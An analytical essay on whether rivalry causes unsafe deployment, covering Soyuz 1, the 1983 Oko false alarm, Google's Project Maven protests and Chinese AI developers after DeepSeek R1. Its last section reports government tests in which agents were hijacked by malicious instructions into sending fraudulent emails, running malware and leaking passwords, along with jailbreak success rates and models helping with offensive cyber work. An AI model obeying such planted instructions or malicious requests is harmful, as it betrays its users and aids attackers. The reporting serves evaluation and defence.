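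The official investigators blamed a difference in pressure. When the lid of the parachute container came off at altitude, normal air pressure inside the cabin squeezed the container's walls inwards and jammed the parachute. None of the three uncrewed craft could have revealed this fault. One broke up before its parachute could open, one never left the ground, and the hole in the third equalised the pressure. Four drop tests had also missed it, which the investigators attributed to chance. Some engineers later suggested instead that factory workers had departed from the approved procedure when baking the heat-protection material, leaving the inside of the container rough and sticky. Others at the factory denied this.

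Under either explanation, the second Soyuz had the same defect, and its three cosmonauts would almost certainly have died too if it had flown. One more uncrewed flight, with an intact heat shield, would therefore probably have exposed the problem. Komarov very probably died because that test was not done, even though nobody who opposed the launch had thought of the parachutes.

Popular accounts are more dramatic. Vice, for example, reports that engineers knew of 203 flaws, that cosmonauts and engineers listed them in a ten-page report, and that a KGB officer named Venyamin Russayev passed it to his superiors without effect. The story appears to depend largely on Russayev's recollections. The Space Review, citing the published diaries of Vasilii Mishin, the chief designer, reports that technical heads told a meeting on 14 April of at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft. The two figures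 may cover different things, but the lower one has the better source. Neither helps much to explain the death, since no one had been worrying about the fault that caused it.

Komarov was calm and precise through a day of failures. In some versions of the story he curses the engineers as he falls, or says goodbye to his weeping wife, but the recordings contain nothing like this. During the final fall his main radio antennas were useless because they were attached to parachute lines that never deployed properly, and nobody was in range of the remaining antenna.

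The race clearly influenced the decision to launch Soyuz 1. The Space Review concludes that the American lead in crewed flight ultimately motivated it, and TIME's *Death of a Cosmonaut*, written just after the crash, took it as nearly certain that the Soviet Union had meant to overtake a "faltering" Apollo. In 1990 Mishin complained of officials who shouted "Let's go, let's go!" at exhausted engineers. But he denied that pressure had caused mistakes, which he had an obvious interest in doing, arguing that no supervisor would have approved a system he doubted. General Nikolai Kamanin, who trained the cosmonauts, told the authorities in March that he had full confidence in the flight. On 15 April he wrote in his diary that he lacked that confidence but did not have strong enough grounds to object.

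Besides competing with America, Soviet leaders wanted an achievement to mark May Day, which was a week away, and the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution that autumn. The Space Review gives at least as much weight to a management culture that discouraged dissent. If the Americans had not been ahead, the anniversaries would still have created pressure to launch Soyuz 1, though probably less.

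Soyuz 1 looks like the kind of gamble that Stafford and colleagues predict from a competitor that is behind but close enough to catch up. But the Soviet programme had taken similar risks when it was ahead. In 1965 it carried out the first spacewalk without a fully successful test mission beforehand. The crew survived, and planners in 1967 may have concluded that such risks were acceptable.

### The false alarm of 1983

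A nuclear power that relies on land-based missiles wants to know about an attack before it arrives. By the end of the 1960s, the United States was preparing to deploy satellites to detect missiles' hot exhaust, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The Soviet Union began its own system, Oko ("eye"), "to make up for lost time", according to *Early warning satellites in Russia* (2005). Radar gave Soviet leaders perhaps 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites could extend that to about 30.

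Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that each Oko satellite followed an elongated orbit and spent about six hours a day in a position to see the American missile fields. It looked at them sideways, across the edge of the Earth, so that the flame of a rising missile would stand out against the blackness of space. This worked with simpler sensors than looking straight down, where the ground and clouds form a bright background. Soviet engineers lacked the more advanced sensors, although Podvig thinks cost and the location of ground stations mattered about as much to the choice.

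The Soviet early-warning satellite system, Oko, was unreliable for years. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The satellites carried explosive charges that went off if they lost contact with the ground, and these charges destroyed 11 of the first 31. The armed forces accepted Oko for limited combat service in 1978, when it rarely had more than two working satellites. Until 1981 those satellites weren't in a position to see the operational American missile bases. The armed forces put the system on full combat duty in 1982, although Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that it was not fully ready.

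Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at the control centre near Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the early-warning satellite, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the Sun were almost exactly in line then. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. This explanation is inferred from the geometry, but it fits Podvig's description of software that could not handle reflections properly.

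The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. Physics Today reports that he also distrusted the satellites, and that the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. His distrust was well informed because his regular job was improving Oko's software.

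Petrov is often called the man who saved the world, which probably overstates his role. He could not launch anything, and the alarm still had to pass through several more levels of command. Chatham House describes both sides' arsenals as being on near hair-trigger alert at the time. Podvig, by contrast, concludes that Soviet planners gave the warning system only a limited role in nuclear operations. They had designed their forces to survive a first strike and then retaliate, so leaders would probably have waited for explosions on Soviet soil. Still, Petrov correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false, in a year when they were unusually ready to believe in an American attack.

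The evidence that haste caused the false alarm is limited. Forden and colleagues write that Soviet engineers had "rushed" the equipment into service, but they write this while reporting Petrov's belief that investigators tried to make him a scapegoat. Ten years passed between the first satellite and full combat duty. A longer trial might not have found the fault, because satellites had been watching the missile bases since early 1981 and two autumns had passed without a known alarm of this kind. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that September 1983 may have been the first time the Sun lined up in this way since the system entered service. Rivalry explains why the Soviet Union built Oko and helps explain why it put up with such poor satellites, but no document links the missed reflection to a skipped check.

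### Whether accidents correct a race

Both sides in the Moon race survived their disasters and made changes, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues the first disaster decides the outcome. NASA strictly limited combustible material in the cabin, designed a hatch that opened quickly and set up a safety office independent of the flight programme. The first crewed Apollo flight took place in October 1968, about 20 months late. Soviet engineers made the parachute container wider, conical and smooth inside, and added a separate way to release the small parachute. According to Benningfield (2017), in a script for the radio programme StarDate, the redesign took 18 months and ended the Soviet Union's chances of reaching the Moon first.

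The Soviet planners skipped a test to catch up and fell further behind as a result. This is a serious argument against the claim that competition produces careless deployment. A developer or an army that expected a failure to set it back in this way would have a selfish reason to test thoroughly, and that reason would be stronger in a closer race.

Soviet planners had just seen the fatal Apollo fire, and they launched Soyuz 1 anyway. On 9 March 1967, six weeks after the fire, Kamanin told Warsaw Radio that unnecessary haste had killed the American astronauts and that the Soviets were not in such a hurry. Komarov died on Soyuz 1 less than seven weeks later. An accident slows the competitor that has it, but a rival may see it as an opportunity or as proof of the other side's incompetence.

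Learning from accidents was also easier for spacecraft than it is likely to be for AI. Nobody could dispute that Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 had failed, and the victims were national heroes whose deaths their governments could not ignore. Investigators also had wreckage to examine. After the Apollo fire, they burned a full-scale replica of the cabin. According to a journalist quoted in *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch site, the test fire matched the real one almost to the second. The American board reported within ten weeks. The Soviet commission worked in secret and took until autumn 1968, but it too changed the design.

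Oko's fault, by contrast, stayed hidden until an unusual combination of sunlight, cloud and orbit triggered it. Software often fails like this, and Scharre's warning that machine-learning systems fail in unfamiliar ways suggests that AI will be worse. The Soviet Union learned from the false alarm. In 1984 it began keeping a satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic to view the missile fields from a second angle, and engineers later altered the software. But a false report of a missile attack becomes obvious within half an hour, when no missiles arrive. If an AI system wrongly rejects a loan application or picks the wrong building on an aerial photograph, people may act on the result without ever discovering the mistake.

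We can't tell from these cases how much safer the programmes would have been without a rival. Some programmes fail without one, as the Osprey did. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, 19 years after the Apollo fire and long after the Moon race had ended. Managers had approved the launch despite engineers' warnings about the cold. The seven crew members accounted for half of the deaths in the Los Angeles Times' *14 Deaths in U.S., Soviet Space Programs*. Schedule pressure and confidence after earlier successes can evidently return without a foreign competitor, even in an organisation where they have already contributed to a fatal accident.

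The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union, but its warning system failed too, so it would be wrong to blame Oko's failure simply on Soviet haste. American computers falsely reported Soviet attacks in 1979 and 1980. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces the defence secretary's advice to President Carter to expect another false alert and rely on "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis. Such safeguards worked on both sides.

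They may work less well with AI. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people normally don't know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, and so can't be certain that its assessment is right. Petrov was judging a claim simple enough to doubt, had expert knowledge of the software, and could compare the claim with data from separate radars. An officer who has to approve a long list of an AI system's recommendations, with little time for each and no independent source to check them against, has none of these advantages.

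## Google's staff and Project Maven, 2018: why researchers refuse

Stanislav Petrov distrusted the Soviet satellites partly because his regular job was improving their software. The researchers and engineers who build an AI system have comparable knowledge of it, and some of them refuse to build it for armed forces. The best-known refusal was at Google in 2018, over the Pentagon's Project Maven.

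### The contract and the protest

Maven began with computer vision, software that detects and classifies objects in images. Google won an 18-month contract to work on it (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*). According to 9to5Google, the company supplied open-source software for recognising objects in drone footage, which its cloud customers could already use. Google said the software would handle only unclassified data and would flag images for people to review.

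Fortune (2018) reported that many employees were angry when Gizmodo, a technology news site, revealed the work in March 2018. Google told Gizmodo that the technology was for "non-offensive uses only". Staff then circulated a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel Maven and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They also argued that the project would damage Google's brand and that the company could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to others.

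The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures in early April, and Software Ethics Casebook puts the later total at nearly 4,000. The signers were less than 6 per cent of the 70,000 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, but they included dozens of senior engineers. Google promised new ethical principles in April. By mid-May about a dozen employees had resigned. In June the company announced that it would not renew the contract and would not support the use of AI in weapons. Its new AI principles also ruled out surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms.

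The employees got less than they had asked for. Google let the contract expire instead of cancelling it, and its pledge covered weapons, a narrower category than "warfare technology". Because the software was open source, the Pentagon could presumably keep using it, though without help from Google's engineers.

### The KAIST boycott

Academics in different countries made a similar protest that spring, against KAIST, a leading South Korean university that had opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. CGTN's *AI experts call for boycotting S. Korea university on developing ‘killer robots’* quotes a Korean newspaper's report that the centre would be "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Other local reports mentioned armed quadcopters and unmanned submarines.

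More than 50 AI researchers from 30 countries replied with an *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). They included Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies much of modern AI, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. They said they would boycott all collaboration with KAIST until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He quickly gave that assurance, and they called off the boycott.

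Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* overstates the result in its title. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* reports that KAIST denied ever intending to build autonomous weapons. KAIST may have dropped a plan, or only promised not to do something it had never meant to do. The signatories accepted its word and had not demanded inspections or the closure of the centre. Still, the threat led KAIST to make a public commitment within days, probably because a research university depends on foreign colleagues more than an arms company does.

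### The reasons for refusing

Many objectors don't want to help kill people. When Aiken and colleagues asked AI professionals for the most convincing reason not to work on a Pentagon project, 59 per cent mentioned doing harm. On this view, an engineer who improves a system for finding targets shares responsibility for the strikes that follow, even if somebody else picks the target and fires. Calling the work "non-offensive" doesn't excuse it, because analysing drone footage can be a step towards an attack.

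Some employees' objections depend on who is fighting and how. René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, resigned in June 2026. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) quotes his farewell letter, in which he argued that the US government had repeatedly broken international law under the heading of "any lawful purpose". Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, resigned that October over its work for the American and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she told Biddle such technology makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war.

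Other researchers might accept a military purpose but doubt that the systems are reliable enough. Andreas Kirsch, who left DeepMind shortly before Liguori, called current models "not robust enough" for classified military use, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Human review may not solve the problem, because if an AI system selects hundreds of targets and an operator has little time, it is almost impossible to check them all properly for errors, said Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team. Of the reasons for refusing, doubt about reliability bears most directly on whether haste causes deployment errors. It is also the one that better engineering could remove, so it is a better reason to wait than to refuse permanently.

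The KAIST signatories argued that the centre would accelerate an arms race, that autonomous weapons would let wars be fought faster and on a larger scale, and that terrorists might obtain them. The first argument fits the security dilemma that Scharre describes. If one country's new weapon leads its rival to build the same thing, the researchers who developed it have made nobody safer. A rival may also build the weapon even if these researchers refuse. A boycott with members in 30 countries addresses that problem better than a petition inside one American company, though it still depends on researchers in the rival country joining.

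Since 2018, researchers' loss of control over how their work is later used has become a more important reason to refuse. Liguori worked on routing electricity through power grids, but a general-purpose model can serve a power company and an army equally well. In April 2026, while Google was negotiating to put its Gemini models on classified Pentagon networks, employees wrote to Pichai that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (News India Times, *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*). After Google signed, Kirsch complained that the company seemed to have no right to veto particular uses and little ability to see them. This worries people who care about safety as well as pacifists, because a developer can't fix failures it doesn't know about.

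Finally, some researchers feel they belong to an international community, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 54 per cent worked in North America, but only 27 per cent had taken their first degree there, and 39 per cent had taken it in Asia. For many of them, a weapon meant to deter a foreign adversary might be aimed at the country where they grew up. On a scale from 0 to 3, their average trust was 2.12 in scientific associations and 0.83 in the armed forces of the country where they worked. Military secrecy also conflicts with ordinary academic practice, and one professional surveyed by Aiken and colleagues named the inability to publish results as a reason to stay away.

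### What the surveys found

Zhang and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 of them (17 per cent) answered at least part of the questionnaire. In the military questions, they asked each person about two of three technologies, and whether they would "support or oppose" researchers in the country where they worked developing each one for its armed forces or intelligence agencies. The questionnaire defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them.

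| Kind of work | Average answer (−2 = strongly oppose, 2 = strongly support) | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
| Military logistics, such as storing and transporting supplies | 0.5 | 6% |

Among respondents, 59 per cent supported Google's decision not to renew its Maven contract and 9 per cent opposed it. If their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31 per cent expected to resign or threaten to. Such answers probably overstate what people would do. At Google, thousands signed the letter and about a dozen left. But Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and the company gave way before most of the signatories had to decide whether to leave.

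The survey provides little support for the idea that researchers mainly fear a race. They rated the importance of "Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" at 1.77 out of 3, the lowest of 13 issues, while the American public rated it 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the wording may explain part of the difference. The question was about what companies and governments should carefully manage, and a researcher might think the danger is real but doubt that those institutions could manage it.

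Aiken and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found less hostility to military work. They emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies between March and May 2020 and received 160 responses. Of the 140 people who answered the main question, about how they felt doing AI work funded by the Department of Defense, 38 per cent were positive, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Only 7 per cent were extremely negative.

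Willingness also depended on the kind of project. In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read about one hypothetical contract. Eighteen of the 21 people (86 per cent) offered a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief were willing to work on it, compared with eight of the 19 (42 per cent) offered a project to make American soldiers more effective with augmented-reality headsets. The groups were too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the difference between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant.

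Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not represent the industry, because the response rate was 4 per cent. People with strong views in either direction may have been more likely to answer. The two surveys are nevertheless compatible, since the one that found strong opposition asked about weapons that choose their own targets, while the other asked about Pentagon funding in general. CSET later compared its results with those of another survey and found that most technology professionals in both were willing to work on defence projects, depending on the end use.

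Aiken and colleagues also found that rivalry mostly persuades people who already feel positive about Pentagon work. In that group, 40 per cent said that a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9 per cent of those who felt negative. Non-combat work was much more likely than a foreign threat to persuade the second group.

Researchers gave these answers before the Pentagon began putting general-purpose models on its classified networks. In 2019 a researcher could work on logistics and refuse to work on targeting by choosing which project to join. That choice is harder for someone who helps train a model that can be used for both.

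### Reluctance in China

Less is known about researchers in China. Zhang and colleagues found that groups with different educational backgrounds, including people with first degrees from China, were most opposed to work on lethal autonomous weapons and least opposed to work on logistics. But very few respondents worked in China. Only ten of the 126 answers about trust in the American and Chinese militaries came from people based there. The findings therefore mainly describe Chinese graduates who had gone abroad, who may well differ from those who stayed.

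Researchers in China have far less room to refuse in public. The law permits only one trade-union federation, which the Communist Party controls, and the authorities censor organised protest. State media can report objections to military AI elsewhere, as CGTN did with the KAIST boycott, but that doesn't mean a Chinese engineer could safely circulate a letter against a contract with the People's Liberation Army. Those who object may instead quietly choose another project or employer, which leaves no public record of their objection.

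The lack of visible protest in China suggests that the Chinese armed forces face less open resistance from the people who build their systems, which is one of the main arguments against refusal in the United States. But the lack of protest is poor evidence that Chinese researchers are willing to do military work.

### The case for taking part

Several executives argue that technology companies owe support to the armed forces of a democracy. Alexander Karp, the head of Palantir, wrote in 2020 that a country that sends people into danger has a duty to give them what they need. Jeff Bezos of Amazon warned that the United States would be in trouble if large technology companies turned away from the Pentagon. Both companies sell to the Pentagon, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives. If armed forces are going to fight anyway, better tools might help them win sooner or avoid hitting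 the wrong people. Toby Walsh, who organised the KAIST boycott, agreed that military AI can save lives.

In *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026), Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly, responded to the staff leaving DeepMind by saying it would be naive to assume that adversaries are not developing AI as fast as possible. He accepted that an intelligence failure caused by AI is "a real risk", and added that safeguards would generally slow progress while American forces had to keep up with their adversaries. He was giving foreign competition as a reason to limit safeguards, as the theory of corner-cutting predicts. But he named no test that he or anyone else had dropped, and he said that a person would still make the final decision to fire.

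Another argument should trouble the objectors more, because it starts from their own concern about safety. If the most careful researchers leave, less careful ones will do the work and the systems will be worse, so people who refuse because the systems are unreliable may be the ones who should be testing them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a related point in 2018, saying that working with the Pentagon would let the company take part in the debate about responsible use. Just under half of the people Aiken and colleagues asked saw the chance to influence the Pentagon as a personal benefit of working with it.

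The strength of this argument depends on whether careful people inside can change anything. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* how he fought the Pentagon agreement from within. According to Financial Express, senior managers insisted that Google would not sign such a deal, and he left after it signed one. A researcher who stays can do little about a system's failures if the Pentagon runs it on a network that Google can't see. The argument is stronger for people who carry out the military's own tests, or whose employer has a contractual right to inspect failures and withdraw a model.

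People who stay can also speak up about safety. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Maven, has questioned whether rapid deployment is compromising rigorous testing, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. It is hard to tell whether Google's departure made Maven less reliable, because there is no version built with Google's continued help for comparison.

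### What became of the refusal

Maven continued without Google, and Palantir built the platform it runs on today. Other companies were less responsive to their staff. In 2018 Microsoft employees asked the company to drop its bid for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, but it went ahead and won the contract the following year.

Google removed its own pledge from its AI principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. NewsGhana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, defended the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI. This is good evidence that leaders at a major AI developer saw rivalry as a reason to give up a restraint. Dropping the pledge wasn't corner-cutting in the strict sense, because the pledge was a limit on what Google would build, not a safety check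 on a system. Google had also been rebuilding its defence business in competition with its domestic rivals Amazon and Microsoft, as Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) notes.

Staff began to object again before Google dropped the pledge. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5 per cent of the laboratory, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. They were concerned about Project Nimbus, which supplies cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reported that Google took no decisive action. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reported that Google fired American employees the same year who had protested against Nimbus.

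More than 600 people, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, signed the April 2026 letter against classified work. Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon within days. On 1 May the US government named it among eight companies with agreements to provide AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The contract allows "any lawful government purpose" but excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, including target selection, unless there is appropriate human oversight and control, so the exclusions depend heavily on what counts as appropriate.

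The 2026 protest was also smaller than the one in 2018, when nearly 4,000 people signed. About two-fifths of the 2026 signatories, roughly 240 people, worked at DeepMind, not many more than in 2024. Opinion inside Google may have shifted, and some of the strongest opponents had already left. Fear probably kept others from signing. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues worried about retaliation and their careers. Google says it has channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

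Google's position had also changed. In 2018, Google lost one contract by giving up Maven. In February 2026 the Pentagon cut off Anthropic entirely after it asked for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI signed a classified agreement soon afterwards. A company that refused could now expect to lose all its defence work to a competitor, so Pichai had much less reason to give in to a petition.

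Some employees have concluded that they need stronger tactics. In May 2026, DeepMind workers called for union recognition and demanded that Google restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Liguori, who helped organise the opposition before she left, later said the staff should have gone on strike.

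## DeepSeek, China's developers and the American response, 2025–2026

When Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, Hassabis cited global competition, which had just begun to look much closer. On 20 January, DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, had released a model named R1. The formal models predict that a laggard within reach of the leader will cut corners, and that the leader will be tempted to do the same as its lead shrinks. The events after R1's release offer a test of both predictions.

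### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had released a preview of its own reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Four months later, R1 roughly matched o1 on published tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price for access to its own service. It reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 from, but this figure left out earlier research and experiments.

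America's lead had seemed to rest on chips and money. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes the two events as a double shock for Chinese developers. The lead looked less secure once DeepSeek, working under those restrictions, could follow OpenAI so closely. On 27 January 2025 investors sold technology shares, and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value.

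R1 changed what Americans believed about the gap with China, though it didn't prove that China had caught up. On the day of the crash, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised R1 and wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". His statement is direct evidence that a Chinese competitor made an American developer hurry, but not that OpenAI cut corners, because he didn't mention shortening any tests.

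### What government testers found

In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The best American model was ahead on almost all of the 19 benchmarks, and it solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best.

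The differences in security were much larger. CAISI tried to hijack agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as handling email, by giving them malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those running on leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

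The US government, a rival of China's, ran this test and was open about its interest in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and credited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI also measured how often models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives, which is a fair question but has little to do with corner-cutting. The choice of American models also mattered. Hansen, a technology reporter at MeriTalk, pointed out that CAISI left out xAI's Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful language.

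Politics seems to have affected the timing too. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official describes seeing CAISI test R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months while its leaders hesitated.

The basic finding is still credible because testers with other loyalties have also found weaknesses. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank in Beijing, released safety evaluations of 15 models from three Chinese companies, including two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the academy's tests have identified high risks in Chinese models, though the academy anonymized most of the results. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive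 cyber operations. Told to attack a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so these scores do not compare the models' safety.

Other recent results are more favourable to Chinese developers. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against the model. It held out longer against attacks tailored to it than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the American closed models. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused any of the ten tasks CAISI set that involved building working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biological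 questions more often than American models did.

CAISI tested downloaded copies of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models on its own servers, and it warns that the developers' services might behave differently, especially on safeguards. The downloaded copy is arguably the right one to test for deliberate misuse, because anyone who has it can remove its safeguards.

### What developers publish

Outside testers usually examine a model after its release, so developers' own checks beforehand matter. Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing, found in 2026 that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside any release in the previous year, according to *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a Korea Times column by Catherine Thorbecke.

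The research firm SemiAnalysis found even less disclosure when it counted individual models. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm examined 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to 31 of them, and only nine had results available by launch. The two findings are compatible because a company satisfies Concordia's measure with one report in a year, while SemiAnalysis counted every model. Neither finding measures how much testing companies do in private.

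SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would all meet Concordia's more lenient standard, since they publish safety reports with some of their major releases. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a stricter comparison. Seven experts graded nine companies on the same 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June.

| Company | Home country | Overall grade | Grade for risk assessment |
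|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C | C+ |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | F |
| xAI | United States | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F |

The grades don't divide neatly by country. Elon Musk's xAI did worse overall than two Chinese companies, and the French company Mistral came last. On risk assessment, the category closest to pre-release checks, all three Chinese companies failed and none of the American ones did. Companies also get credit for openness, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not answer the index's questionnaire. The institute's campaign against superintelligence may make its experts harsh, but they applied the same standard to every company.

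Chinese practice has begun to change. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, which DeepSeek had commissioned, appeared in November 2026. Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on them. The assessment is a real check, but users didn't have its results at launch. If "0813" is a release date, as the number in R1-0528 was, the assessment came out about three months after the model.

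Self-reported results also need outside confirmation. The earlier V4 Pro was only about two months behind American models by DeepSeek's own figures, but CAISI measured a gap of eight months using tests it had chosen in advance, some of which were not public.

### Rules and research in China

The Chinese government requires a check that American federal law does not. Under measures issued in 2023, companies must register any chatbot or image generator that they offer to the public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* compares the process to licensing and reports that it had covered 302 systems by the end of 2024. To register, companies test the model on a bank of questions about content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Registration presumably slows Chinese companies down, so China is probably not racing without restraint. But a model can pass these tests and still help someone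 break into a computer.

SemiAnalysis says China's AI rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess what a powerful model could do. China's latest AI safety framework lists risks such as models deceiving their evaluators, but it doesn't impose duties based on a model's capabilities. The recent revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI without creating new obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

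Competition may weaken even China's existing rules. CSET's introduction to its translation of a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, questions whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese industry. This pressure comes from competition among Chinese companies and would exist without American rivals. Regulators have also made concessions. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final rules on AI companions banned virtual partners for children but dropped duties that companies would have struggled to carry out.

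Chinese research on AI safety is growing quickly. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites Concordia's database, which recorded a couple of Chinese safety papers a month in 2023 and between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has worked with Concordia on a method for managing frontier risks and published its own test results. This work shows that Chinese scientists take the dangers seriously, but not that commercial developers delay a release when a test goes badly.

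### Did DeepSeek cut corners to catch up?

This evidence gives some support to the prediction about laggards. Chinese developers trail American ones, their models have mostly had weaker safeguards, and they publish fewer tests. The index shows a similar pattern among companies in general, since the three with the best grades are also leading developers. But leaders can afford more safety staff, so the pattern might exist even if nobody skimped on safety to go faster.

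The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that in December 2024, a month before R1, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies promised to have testers look for severe threats in their models and to be open about what their most advanced systems could do. These promises resembled those that developers from several countries had made in Seoul earlier that year. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of Chinese commitments and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul ones. It also described compliance outside China as patchy, so developers who are behind in the race are not the only ones breaking their promises.

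Nothing in these evaluations shows that DeepSeek omitted a test because of an American competitor. It may instead have had too few people, faced pressure from Chinese competitors, or concentrated on the political content that its regulators examine. Chinese developers have also recently added checks while still trying to catch up, which counts against a simple version of the prediction.

There is even less evidence of harm. According to Just Security, the security firm CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on topics the Communist Party considers sensitive. Testing could catch this kind of fault before customers rely on the code, but the article does not link any breach to it.

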